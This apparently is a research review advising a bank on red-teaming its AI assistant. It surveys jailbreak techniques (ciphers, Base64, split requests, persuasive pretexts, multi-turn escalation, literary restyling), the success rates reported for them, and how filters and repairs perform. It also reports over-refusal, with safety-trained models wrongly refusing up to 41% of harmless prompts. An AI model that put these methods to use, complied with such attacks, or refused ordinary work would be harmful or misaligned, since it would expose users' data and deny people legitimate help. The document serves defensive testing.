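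The attacker can then adjust the difficulty. Huang and colleagues varied how many letters their encodings replaced and found that a moderate number worked best on the two small models they tested this way. The models recognized the request and refused when the encoding changed too few letters, and produced nonsense when it changed too many. Berezin and colleagues found that some models were more vulnerable when the message explained how to solve the task, and others when it gave no hints.

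Switching technique helps too, because different ciphers succeed on different requests. *MetaCipher* found that trying another cipher after a failure helped more against the safer models, where the successes of any two ciphers overlapped less. However, its 93% and 45% figures pool the results of separate ciphers, so they show the benefit of using several ciphers, not of choosing well among them. The bank could test whether Goblin's choices add anything by running Promptfoo's fixed encodings on the same goals with the same total number of messages.

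Several turns also let the attacker spread the pieces of a split request across more messages. If the input filter checks each message separately, it never checks the whole request, and the model has to infer it from the pieces. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this ability with fragments scattered through a long text. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model were safe every time when the harmful request appeared explicitly, but less reliable when they had to infer it. The training also raised the share of harmless prompts wrongly refused in a standard test, from 1.6% for the original model to 41.2% and 36.4% for the safety-trained versions.

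An attacker can also combine any of these techniques with persuasion, for instance by giving a plausible reason for using a code.

### Is a decoded answer as useful as a plain one?

A reply can count as a breach and still be of little use to the attacker. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent obfuscated requests to seven small open models. Their judge, itself one of the seven, rated 62.3% of the replies at least partly harmful but only 7.1% fully harmful. These figures may be too high, since a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm.

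Encoded replies are also harder to judge because they must first be made readable. Huang and colleagues decoded each reply, used a second model to correct small errors, and had people review every reply that the automated judge marked unsafe. The reviewers confirmed a breach only if the reply was practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss of quality without harmful material. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the answers with the known solutions. The jailbreak tax is the proportion of normal accuracy that the model loses, counting only the replies in which it gave an answer:

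jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues found a tax as high as 92%, on mathematics. The largest losses came from PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, so a jailbreak can lower answer quality without encoding the request. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples for the model to imitate, reduced accuracy only slightly, but it got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions in one test.

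Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence about encodings, since 19 of their 28 jailbreaks use ciphers. They measured accuracy on five sets of harmless biology questions. Averaged over the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, so a less persistent attacker would probably lose more accuracy. They measured accuracy separately from whether an attack gets past safeguards, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current filters.

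Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from capability when they compared Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. The studies used different models and mostly different attacks, which may explain the disagreement. Decoding skill probably also matters. In transcripts from three Claude models, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with successful decoding (r = 0.79), which suggests that the weaker models often failed at decoding, before they tried to answer the question.

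The loss also depends on the task. Across the Claude models, it averaged 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall and 21.8% on a set that requires more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, some jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

For the bank, this means an encoding may work better for some attack goals than for others. To leak a stranger's transactions, the assistant only has to look up a record and copy it, so an encoded request may work about as well as a plain one. A multi-step fraudulent refund gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the goal is a set of criminal instructions, the judge has to assess whether they are correct and complete, because a garbled set would still look like a breach.

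## Which weaknesses does each kind of test expose?

A model may break a safety rule because other parts of its training outweigh the rule, or because its safety training never covered the kind of input it received. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls these failures competing objectives and mismatched generalization, respectively. Persuasion mainly exposes competing objectives, and encodings mismatched generalization, though neither match is exact.

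Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to be safe. An attacker can write a message so that refusing it would go against the first two aims. In one attack, researchers told GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Training favors following this harmless instruction, and text that opens enthusiastically seldom continues with a refusal. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", the figure fell to 6%.

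Base64 illustrates mismatched generalization. GPT-4 could decode it, but its training probably included few examples of refusing requests written in it. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time, and also asking for an encoded reply raised that to 34%.

Later work usually classifies pretexts under competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request framed as an educational question, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts research pretexts in the same category.

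Some evidence suggests that models answer requests they can recognize as harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked models to classify requests and separately sent them the same requests to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A model may recognize harm more easily when asked to look for it, so this doesn't prove that the models noticed the harm while answering. *HARC* (2026) found that in some layers of two small open models, the internal signals for harm and for refusal were largely separate, so an attack might suppress refusal without hiding the harm from the model.

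### Cases that fit neither match

Some readable attacks exploit mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues' examples include a long run of unrelated requests and requests for answers in an unusual format. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal restricts the form of the answer, but it exploits competing objectives. A breach by Goblin therefore doesn't show that the model lacked safety training on strange inputs.

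It is also hard to tell which weakness gradual escalation exposes. In the Crescendo conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, earlier turns made the model internally represent a forbidden answer as more harmless. If that is typical, the model fails to recognize the harm in that context, rather than recognizing it and answering anyway, as competing objectives would suggest.

Other failures have little to do with safety training. For example, a customer might falsely tell the bank's assistant that this year's fee refund never arrived, and the assistant might issue another. An honest customer could send the same message. The assistant needs the refund record to tell the two apart, and training it to refuse doesn't provide that record.

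### The Four-Checkpoint study

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to locate failures more precisely. They divided a model's defenses by stage, input or output, and by what each defense has to detect, literal wording or intent. This gives four checkpoints, and they designed 13 techniques to get past them:

- **Input-literal:** look-alike characters, a request split into variables, and euphemisms.
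- **Input-intent:** pretexts of research, prevention, fiction and forensic training.
- **Output-literal:** answers laid out as pseudocode, components or a comparison table, with instructions to avoid harmful words.
- **Output-intent:** questions about detecting a crime, analyzing the evidence or describing past cases, instead of how to commit it.

Applying the techniques to 81 harmful requests, and also sending each request unchanged, produced 3,312 single-turn cases across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

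A judge model scored each reply as a full refusal (0), partial leak (0.33), majority leak (0.67) or full compliance (1). The weighted attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores, while the strict ASR is the share of replies that fully complied. For example, four replies, one at each level, would give a weighted ASR of 50% and a strict ASR of 25%. Across the study, the weighted ASR was 52.7% and the strict ASR was 22.6%.

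The table gives the weighted ASR for each model, with the strict ASR in brackets.

| Checkpoint | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 7% (2%) | 7% (2%) | 21% (11%) | 12% |
| Input-literal | 10% (3%) | 8% (3%) | 22% (12%) | 13% |
| Input-intent | 62% (7%) | 45% (3%) | 72% (33%) | 60% |
| Output-literal | 87% (61%) | 51% (24%) | 78% (34%) | 72% |
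| Output-intent | 82% (47%) | 80% (39%) | 78% (33%) | 79% |

Look-alike characters and split requests did slightly worse than asking directly on all three models. Claude sometimes pointed out that the user had split the request, and then refused. Euphemisms did better than asking directly, with weighted rates of 15% to 34%. The study didn't test Base64 or ciphers, so we can infer little about harder encodings from the 13%.

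The weighting matters most for pretexts. Under the strict measure, pretexts raised Claude's rate only from 2% to 3%, but the weighted rate rose from 7% to 45% because many replies contained most of the requested information. Whether that counts as a serious failure depends on the goal. Disclosing most of a stranger's bank statement is clearly a breach, but most of a fraud method may be freely available and of little practical use.

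The output figures are harder to interpret because the judge may have counted some ordinary security advice as leakage. It was given only the category of harm, not the original request, and a question about how banks detect fraud has legitimate answers. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the targets, though its labels matched manual labels on 91 of 100 replies.

The output techniques also included pretexts, so their 72% and 79% reflect the combined effect of the pretext and the output technique. The researchers inferred the checkpoints from replies, without seeing any filters, and describe the four-part pipeline as an abstraction. The results therefore show that combining a pretext with a change in the form of the answer worked well, but not that an output filter checked the answer and failed to detect the harm.

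The study also leaves open which of Wei's failure modes pretexts exploit. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju attribute the gap between literal and intent techniques to mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training covered explicit requests better than disguised ones. But a pretext could also work by making an answer seem helpful. For the bank, the practical finding is that a model that resists altered spelling may not resist a plausible story. The models tested are more than a generation old, and the study had no multi-turn attacks, so its exact rates are weak evidence of how a current assistant would do in a conversation.

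### Why a guardrail can be weak where the model is strong

The tests of encodings showed that a small input filter may be unable to decode a request that the main model can. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity".

A filter may also miss an attack because its training didn't cover that kind of request. A general-purpose filter learns categories such as violence, hate speech and crime. A polite request for a second refund fits none of them, even if the bank's instructions clearly forbid second refunds. The main model at least has those instructions in its context.

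Filters vary widely in how well they detect even plain harmful requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including specialized filters and general language models asked to classify text. The specialized filter Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 94.9% of the plain harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4%, and the much smaller ShieldGemma-2B detected only 18.3%.

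They then disguised both harmful and harmless requests. A filter that responds to the content of a disguised request should flag only the harmful ones, while a filter that responds only to the disguise will flag both. The table shows the share of requests that each of five systems flagged. The encodings include Base64, simple ciphers and look-alike digits, and the persuasive prompts use role-play, authority, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings.

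| System used as a filter | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless | Persuasive, harmful | Persuasive, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 0% | 95.0% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 81% | 67.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 1% | 92.4% | 7% |
| PIGuard | 79.5% | 79% | 91.3% | 94% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 62% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have decoded the encoded requests, since it caught most of the harmful ones without flagging any harmless ones. PIGuard flagged harmful and harmless encoded requests at almost the same rate, so it was probably reacting to the encoding itself. Prompt Guard 2 missed every encoded request and flagged most persuasive prompts, whether or not they were harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini had nearly opposite weaknesses, so the attacks that a general model misses as a filter depend on which model is used.

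False alarms do more harm when a filter targets persuasive prompts than when it targets encoded ones. Few bank customers have reason to write in Base64, so the bank could block all encoded messages and inconvenience very few people. But customers often write about illness, debt and urgent bills, and a filter that treats such stories as attacks would block people who need help. The persuasive prompts in the benchmark were more elaborate than most customer messages, however, so the bank should measure false alarms on its own conversations.

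Some disguises get past almost every filter. When Waibl and colleagues drew requests in ASCII art, which forms large letters out of keyboard characters, the median general model detected 10.1% of them. The specialized detectors had a median of 43.1%, but the two that did best also flagged most of the harmless drawings. The benchmark didn't send the requests to a target model, so it can't show how many would have led to a usable answer.

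Combining techniques didn't make attacks harder for filters to detect. General models detected a median of 85.3% of attacks with one technique and 88.5% with three or more. For specialized detectors, the figure rose from 58.9% to 78.8%. False alarms also rose, from 2.8% to 23.2% for general models and from 51.7% to 76.6% for specialized detectors. Much of the extra detection may therefore be a reaction to strange-looking text. All these attacks came from ten harmful requests, and the harmless versions used to measure false alarms came from only one.

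However, combining techniques can make an attack more likely to succeed against a model. In the 2023 experiments, an attack that combined Base64 with a required opening and a ban on refusal phrases succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-4, while none of the three techniques exceeded 34% alone. Because a combined attack may also be more likely to trip the filter, the bank has to test the model and filter together to learn which effect is larger.

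### Filters and conversations

The measurements above cover single messages. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which proposes a filter for multi-turn attacks, notes that most classifiers can't use earlier turns when assessing a new one. The bank could keep a running score across turns, but a simple one may not help much.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested how well scoring methods separated harmful conversations from harmless ones of similar length and topic. Each method was measured by how often it gave the harmful conversation the higher score in a random pair of one harmful and one harmless conversation, where guessing would get 50%. Taking the highest score of any single message got 55%, scoring a moving window of messages got 54%, and a weighted combination of three risk signals got only 60%. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of harmful conversations, the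 weighted combination also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

Conversation can also undo protection that works on single messages. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens. With a guardrail in place, moving from separate messages to four-turn escalation raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 20 percentage points on all three models. Claude's ASR with the guardrail was 44.2% in conversation, higher than its 33.7% on single messages without the guardrail. A bank that tests its filter only on single messages could easily overestimate how well the filter works in conversation.

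### Running one goal four ways

The bank can locate a weakness by pursuing one goal in four forms. Suppose the goal is to see a stranger's recent transactions, and the four tests are:

- **Plain:** the attacker asks for the transactions directly.
- **Persuasive:** over several turns, the attacker claims to manage the account of a sick relative and then asks for the transactions.
- **Encoded:** the attacker sends the plain request in Base64.
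- **Both:** the attacker sends the persuasive conversation with every message in Base64.

For this purpose, fixed messages are better than Hydra or Goblin. An adaptive attacker would change its approach between tests, so the bank couldn't tell whether the form or the new approach changed the result. The tester should also send a harmless version of each test, as with the Morse code question about opening hours. Here, the harmless version is a request for the customer's own transactions.

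Each test needs several runs. When Dhahbi and Thimmaraju repeated 309 combinations of request, technique and model ten times each, only 48.9% got the same level in all ten runs. Most of the others varied by one level, which can be enough to turn a pass into a failure.

The final reply alone doesn't show which safeguard worked. For every run, the bank should record whether the input filter blocked a message, whether the model tried to look up the stranger's account, and whether the output filter stopped the reply. Suppose the input filter blocks the plain request but passes the other three. The model refuses the persuasive request, but it decodes both Base64 versions and looks up the account, and the output filter lets the transactions through. The assistant passes two of the four tests, but it passes the persuasive one only because the model refused, so a change of model could turn that pass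 into a failure.

The table gives the most useful patterns. "Leaks" means that the stranger's transactions reached the attacker in at least one run.

| Plain | Persuasive | Encoded | Both | Likely weakness | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Any result | Any result | Any result | Nothing enforces the basic rule | Limit what the lookup tool can return |
| Safe | Leaks | Safe | Safe | The assistant accepts an unproven claim, or misses the escalation | Verify the claim in software; judge the whole conversation |
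| Safe | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | The input filter can't read the request and the model doesn't refuse it | Decode before filtering, or block encoded text |
| Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Two separate gaps, or no control over the final result | Limit the tool, then check outputs |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Leaks | Each safeguard covers only part of the attack | Check outputs; decode every turn |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Possibly none | Look at the harmless requests and the logs |

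An assistant might also leak in both the persuasive and the encoded tests but not when the attacker combines the two techniques. This doesn't show that the combination is safe, because the model may have failed to follow a long encoded conversation, or the amount of strange text may have triggered the filter. The bank should fix the two simpler failures and test again.

These readings are hypotheses that the bank can test. If the encoded request gets through, for example, the bank can decode it by hand and run the plain text through the input filter. If the filter now blocks it, adding a decoder is probably the right repair, but if the filter still passes it, a decoder would change nothing.

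### Matching the repair to the failure

**Decoding before filtering** helps when the filter would have caught the plain version. When Yang and colleagues tested customer-service filters against ten attack methods, decoding alone raised the share of attacks that Llama Guard blocked from 57.7% to 76.2%, and fine-tuning alone raised it to 92.3%. But the fine-tuning examples were all harmful, and the harmless test messages were all in plain English, so the filter may have learned to block anything encoded. That would be less of a problem for a bank than for a programming assistant whose users send Base64 for ordinary reasons.

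**Checking outputs** can catch a breach no matter how the attacker phrased the request. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 64.6% of plain harmful requests but 92.1% of harmful replies. OpenAI's moderation service did worse on replies, falling from 74.1% to 69.9%. For the bank, a general harm filter may not help, because a stranger's transactions look much like the customer's own. A better check would compare the account number in the reply with the accounts the customer may see. It would also have to handle encoded replies, perhaps by blocking them.

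**Judging whole conversations** is the natural fix when each message looks harmless but the sequence doesn't. Since simple running scores did little better than chance, the bank may need a language model that reads the full transcript. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* treats such a model as an upper bound on performance rather than a practical filter, because it is slow and expensive. The bank could save money by running it only before a sensitive action, such as a refund or a change of address. Even then, the model can't tell whether a customer's story is true.

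Limiting tool permissions removes the need to recognize the attack. If the lookup tool accepts only accounts that belong to the logged-in customer, neither a made-up family story nor a request written in cipher can make it return someone else's account. The refund tool can also check the yearly limit. An attacker might still persuade the assistant to say that it has issued a refund over the limit, but the tool wouldn't pay it. Without that check, an output filter would be too late, because it checks the reply after the bank has already paid.

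Tool permissions can't stop an attack that needs no tool, such as a request for instructions for a crime, so the bank has to rely on the model and its filters. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju propose a separate fix for each checkpoint, from normalizing altered spelling to checking whether an apparently legitimate answer could enable harm. They haven't tested these fixes, or whether an existing filter such as Llama Guard would have stopped their successful attacks.

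After any repair, the bank should rerun all four tests along with the harmless versions. A new decoder may stop the encoded attack but not the persuasive one, and a stricter conversation judge may start refusing customers who really are in financial difficulty.

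## Which kind of attack succeeds more often against current models?

In the largest recent test, readable attacks that adapted to the target's replies succeeded far more often than fixed encodings. However, only the readable attacks could adapt, so we can't tell from this test whether plain language or adaptation made the difference. Other tests from 2026 provide some evidence on this question but don't settle it.

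### Four kinds of attack on three models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three models from Anthropic: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). It used 7,826 harmful goals and four families of attack:

- **Tree search (TAP):** an attacker model drafts several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and develops those further, for up to three steps.
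- **Iterative refinement (PAIR):** an attacker model reads each refusal and rewrites the request, up to 12 times in each of eight parallel streams.
- **One-shot persuasion (PAP):** an attacker model recasts the request once, for example as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical, and never sees the reply.
- **Static obfuscation (h4rm3l):** software applies one of six fixed transformations to the request.

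The table gives the ASR, here the share of attempts that ended in a confirmed breach.

| Attack | Adapts to replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Iterative refinement covered only part of the goals, so its figures are rough. Cost ruled it out for Fable 5.1.

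Success rates differ widely between goals, which the averages don't show. With tree search and persuasion pooled, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 26.7% of attempts in the phishing and ransomware group, where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). For a bank worried about help with fraud, the results for that goal are more useful than the overall ranking. All three models resisted more than 94% of attempts on privacy goals, but the targets had no customer database to leak from, so this is weak evidence that they would protect a stranger's transactions.

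### Five judges, of whom four must agree

Franco counted breaches in two stages. During the attack, a model scored each reply to steer the search and flag apparent successes. Five judge models from five vendors then assessed every flagged reply, which counted as a breach only if at least four rated it harmful.

On Opus 4.8, the second-stage panel confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged replies from iterative refinement and 54.4% of those from tree search. Relying on the first scorer alone would have made iterative refinement look much stronger than it was.

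The judges also differed in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, but Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20.0% harmful. Because Gemini labeled so few harmful, most confirmed breaches needed a harmful label from all four of the other judges.

For tree search and persuasion together, the table shows how the ASR changes with the number of judges who must agree.

| Judges required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
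|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap places when one judge is enough.

The panel reviewed only replies that the first scorer had flagged, so the published rates are lower bounds. Missed successes may matter most for tree search on Fable 5.1, where the attacker model scored its own results. The panel confirmed 93.8% of those flags, which suggests that the scorer flagged only clear cases and may have missed others.

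Franco also read a random sample of the persuasion breaches on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed. Roughly a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A tester who reads only the first line, or searches for an apology, would count these responses as successful defenses.

### When the model doesn't answer

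Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts. An empty reply can't be harmful, so part of its advantage comes from answering less often. The next table gives the ASR among answered attempts only.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts answered, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
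| Persuasion, answered only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Tree search succeeds at almost the same rate against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Persuasion still succeeds nearly 14 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Franco concludes that the models differ much more in how well they resist framing than in how well they resist search.

That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the three models didn't answer the same prompts. If Fable 5 gave no answer to the most dangerous prompts, its 9.74% comes from an easier set than Opus 4.8's 10.13%.

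The rate over all attempts is the better measure of the bank's risk of exposing customer data, because silence protects the data as well as a refusal does. But a model that doesn't respond to attackers may also fail to respond to customers. The study can't show whether this happens, because all 7,826 goals were harmful.

### A stronger attacker for the newest model?

The study added Fable 5.1 in a second round and changed the attacker model from a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with its refusals removed to a 27-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3.8. Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, but some of that increase may be because the second attacker wrote better.

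Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains all of the change in results. First, the old and new attackers are similar in size and lineage. Second, a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, yet tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety goals as before. Third, a stronger attacker should help all attacks roughly equally, but the success rate of tree search rose much less than that of persuasion.

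The last reason is the weakest. A persuasion attack has only one message, so its success depends on how well the attacker writes it. Tree search can discard poor drafts, so it may gain less from a better writer. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible, but not its size. Franco hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would resolve the question.

### Static is not the same as encoded

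It would be easy to conclude from these results that the bank should run Hydra and skip Goblin. Franco writes that "obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack against frontier models". But the study combined two differences, the form of the message and whether the attacker adapts. Sorting the results by both shows what is missing:

| | Ignores replies | Adapts to replies |
|---|---|---|
| Readable language | Persuasion: 0.42–7.63% | Tree search: 5.02–8.75% |
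| Technical form | Obfuscation: 0.04–0.17% | Not tested |

Goblin belongs in the empty cell.

Comparing the two attacks that ignore replies is fairer. On Opus 4.8, persuasion succeeded on 3.00% of attempts and obfuscation on 0.17%. *PsychJail* (2026), which proposes a persuasion attacker that adapts to replies, also describes the method Franco used for persuasion as static templates. The comparison is still not even, because an attacker model wrote each persuasive message for its specific goal, while the obfuscations were the same for every goal.

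The obfuscation family also isn't purely technical. Two of its six transformations, role-play and a request framed as an encyclopedia article, are readable pretexts. The other four were Base64, character ciphers, split requests, and a run of examples before the request. Franco reports one pooled rate for all six, but the counts set an upper limit on each. Opus 4.8 had 80 confirmed breaches across all six, so even if one transformation had produced all of them, it would have succeeded on only 1.0% of the 7,826 goals. The limit for Fable 5 is 0.2%. The role-play template therefore did very badly too. All six attacks are fixed and well known, which may explain their failure better than their form does.

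The attacks also had unequal budgets, with up to 96 messages per attempt for iterative refinement and one for obfuscation. Such differences are common. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which proposes rules for comparing attacks fairly, lists budgets of 5 queries for persona templates, 36 for disguises and up to 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompts.

About half of the successes of tree search, an "adaptive" attack, may come from a good pretext and several tries rather than from adaptation. In Franco's step-by-step count, 247 of the 477 tree-search successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because the totals don't exactly match the confirmed breaches. At the first step, the attacker has usually drafted several versions of the prompt but hasn't yet read a reply.

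The attackers refined single messages rather than holding conversations, so the target had no earlier turns to be consistent with, and the attackers couldn't spread a request over several turns. Franco recommends that defenders monitor multi-turn conversations. This may be good advice, but the study didn't test it.

The study also left out the instructions, output filters and monitoring that an application would add. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much these layers can change a result. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested versions of the model with different safeguards. An early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when the outer filters were off, but every version refused with full production safeguards. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused even without the filters. Finding the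 early version's weakness required testing it without the filters, although that test alone would have overstated the risk to users.

### Fixed attacks that still work

Attacks can also succeed without adapting. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) used one short, fixed text to raise the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. Polyakov and Kuznetsov's pattern-completion attack on GPT-5.4, described earlier, is another example.

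Encodings can still work. Townsend (2026), in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, reports a technique that hides instructions until the system decrypts them. Franco's near-zero rates come only from Anthropic models, so a bank that uses another vendor's model shouldn't assume they apply.

Some cipher attacks have also succeeded against Anthropic's safeguards in the past. The jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, most of which use ciphers, came largely from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Software can apply all of them from a template, without an attacker model. They are static when sent, but skilled people may have revised them many times first. A static attack that an expert has just tuned is far more dangerous than one from a public collection.

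### Single messages and conversations at Cisco

In Cisco's May 2026 study of closed models, Conley and Chang compared 30,090 single prompts with 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% for single prompts to 24.68% for multi-turn attacks, and the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% to 11.16%. The rate against Amazon's Nova Lite fell to 28.87% for multi-turn attacks. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

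The attacks in the two groups weren't matched, so Nova Lite may have done better in conversation only because the single prompts happened to target its weaknesses. The share of conversations that ended in a breach could also be higher than the multi-turn rate, because the data contain nearly five attacks per conversation.

Conley and Chang divided the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, which Cisco names on its public leaderboard:

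- role-play
- gradual escalation
- misdirection through ambiguous context
- reframing after a refusal
- splitting information into parts and reassembling it

Average success rates ranged from 20.04% for escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Splitting, the closest of the five to an adversarial technique, fell within that range in conversation, whereas its rate was near zero among Franco's fixed transformations. But a conversational attacker can split a request in ordinary language, so this is only weak evidence for Goblin's more exotic methods.

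The choice of target model mattered far more than the choice of attack strategy. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 points. The reasoning setting could also matter more than the strategy. Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 88.30% of multi-turn attacks with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. A bank that changes its model, or turns off reasoning to save money, could change its risk more than an attacker would by switching from escalation to role-play.

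### Why one study finds 22% and another almost nothing

One of Cisco's single-prompt results seems to contradict Franco's. Attacks labeled "token exploitation" succeeded 22.58% of the time, the second-highest rate of any mechanism in the main comparison, while Franco's obfuscations never succeeded more than 0.17% of the time.

The mix of targets probably explains much of the gap. Franco tested only Anthropic models, while Cisco's figure of 22.58% pools 15 models. Across all single prompts, the five Claude models failed on 2.19–3.64% and Nova Micro failed on 64.91%, so the rate on Claude could be very low even though the pooled rate is 22.58%.

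The prompts differed too. Cisco's researchers selected prompts to balance breadth with high success rates, so their collection is weighted toward attacks that work. Franco applied the same six transformations to every goal, whether or not they suited it.

The two studies may have measured different kinds of attack. Cisco's taxonomy labels obfuscation separately from token exploitation, and obfuscation ranked lower. Some or all of Franco's encodings might count as obfuscation under that taxonomy.

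Stricter judging is a less convincing explanation. Conley and Chang used existing success labels without judging the replies again, whereas Franco required four judges to agree. But even if Franco's panel had rejected flagged obfuscation replies at its highest rejection rate, which was for iterative refinement on Opus 4.8, the obfuscation success rate before the panel's review would have been only about 1.1%.

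The models Franco tested are also newer, and developers may have trained them against more of the known encodings. But Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found that even on some older models, two simple disguises, look-alike characters and split requests, worked no better than asking directly.

The target mix and prompt selection are the most likely main causes, but confirming this would require running the same prompts on both sets of models. For now, a bank has some reason to spend little on testing common encodings if its assistant runs on a recent Claude model, but not if it runs on one of the weaker models in Cisco's study.

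### Requests rewritten as literature and theology

Some attacks fall between the two kinds because they are readable but hide the request. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) took harmful requests from a public safety benchmark and had a language model rewrite them in five styles. One style hides the goal in a story, another in bureaucratic language and a third in a theological debate. The target model then has to analyze the text, and a complete analysis would contain the forbidden answer.

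The target has to recover the request before it can answer, as it would with a cipher. But every word is ordinary language, so a filter that decodes Base64 won't find any encoded text.

Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, while the benchmark's overall ASR (here, the share of replies judged unsafe) was 55.75%. The theological style had the highest ASR, at 64.68%. The stream-of-consciousness memoir style had the lowest, at 36.83%, which is still nearly ten times the rate for the original requests.

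The restyled requests were all single messages that, like Franco's encodings, did not adapt to the target's replies. Even Anthropic's models, the most resistant in the benchmark, gave unsafe replies to 16.73% of them. That is about 100 times the rate for obfuscation on Opus 4.8, although the goals, model versions and judges all differed. Galisai and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges, a more lenient rule than Franco's.

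Each rewritten request in the benchmark also came with a demanding analytical task, which may have contributed heavily to the failures, so the benchmark doesn't show that style alone causes them. Galisai and colleagues say their method exploits both competing objectives and safety training that doesn't generalize, the two weaknesses described earlier. A tester could separate the effects of style and task by sending the rewritten text with a plain question, and the plain request with the analytical task.

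The bank could try a similar test by presenting a forbidden refund as a case study for the assistant to interpret. Making sure that one of the attackers tries this matters more than whether it counts as natural language or an adversarial technique.

### Results for the newest models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. It covers models from November 2026 and includes both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks.

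| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
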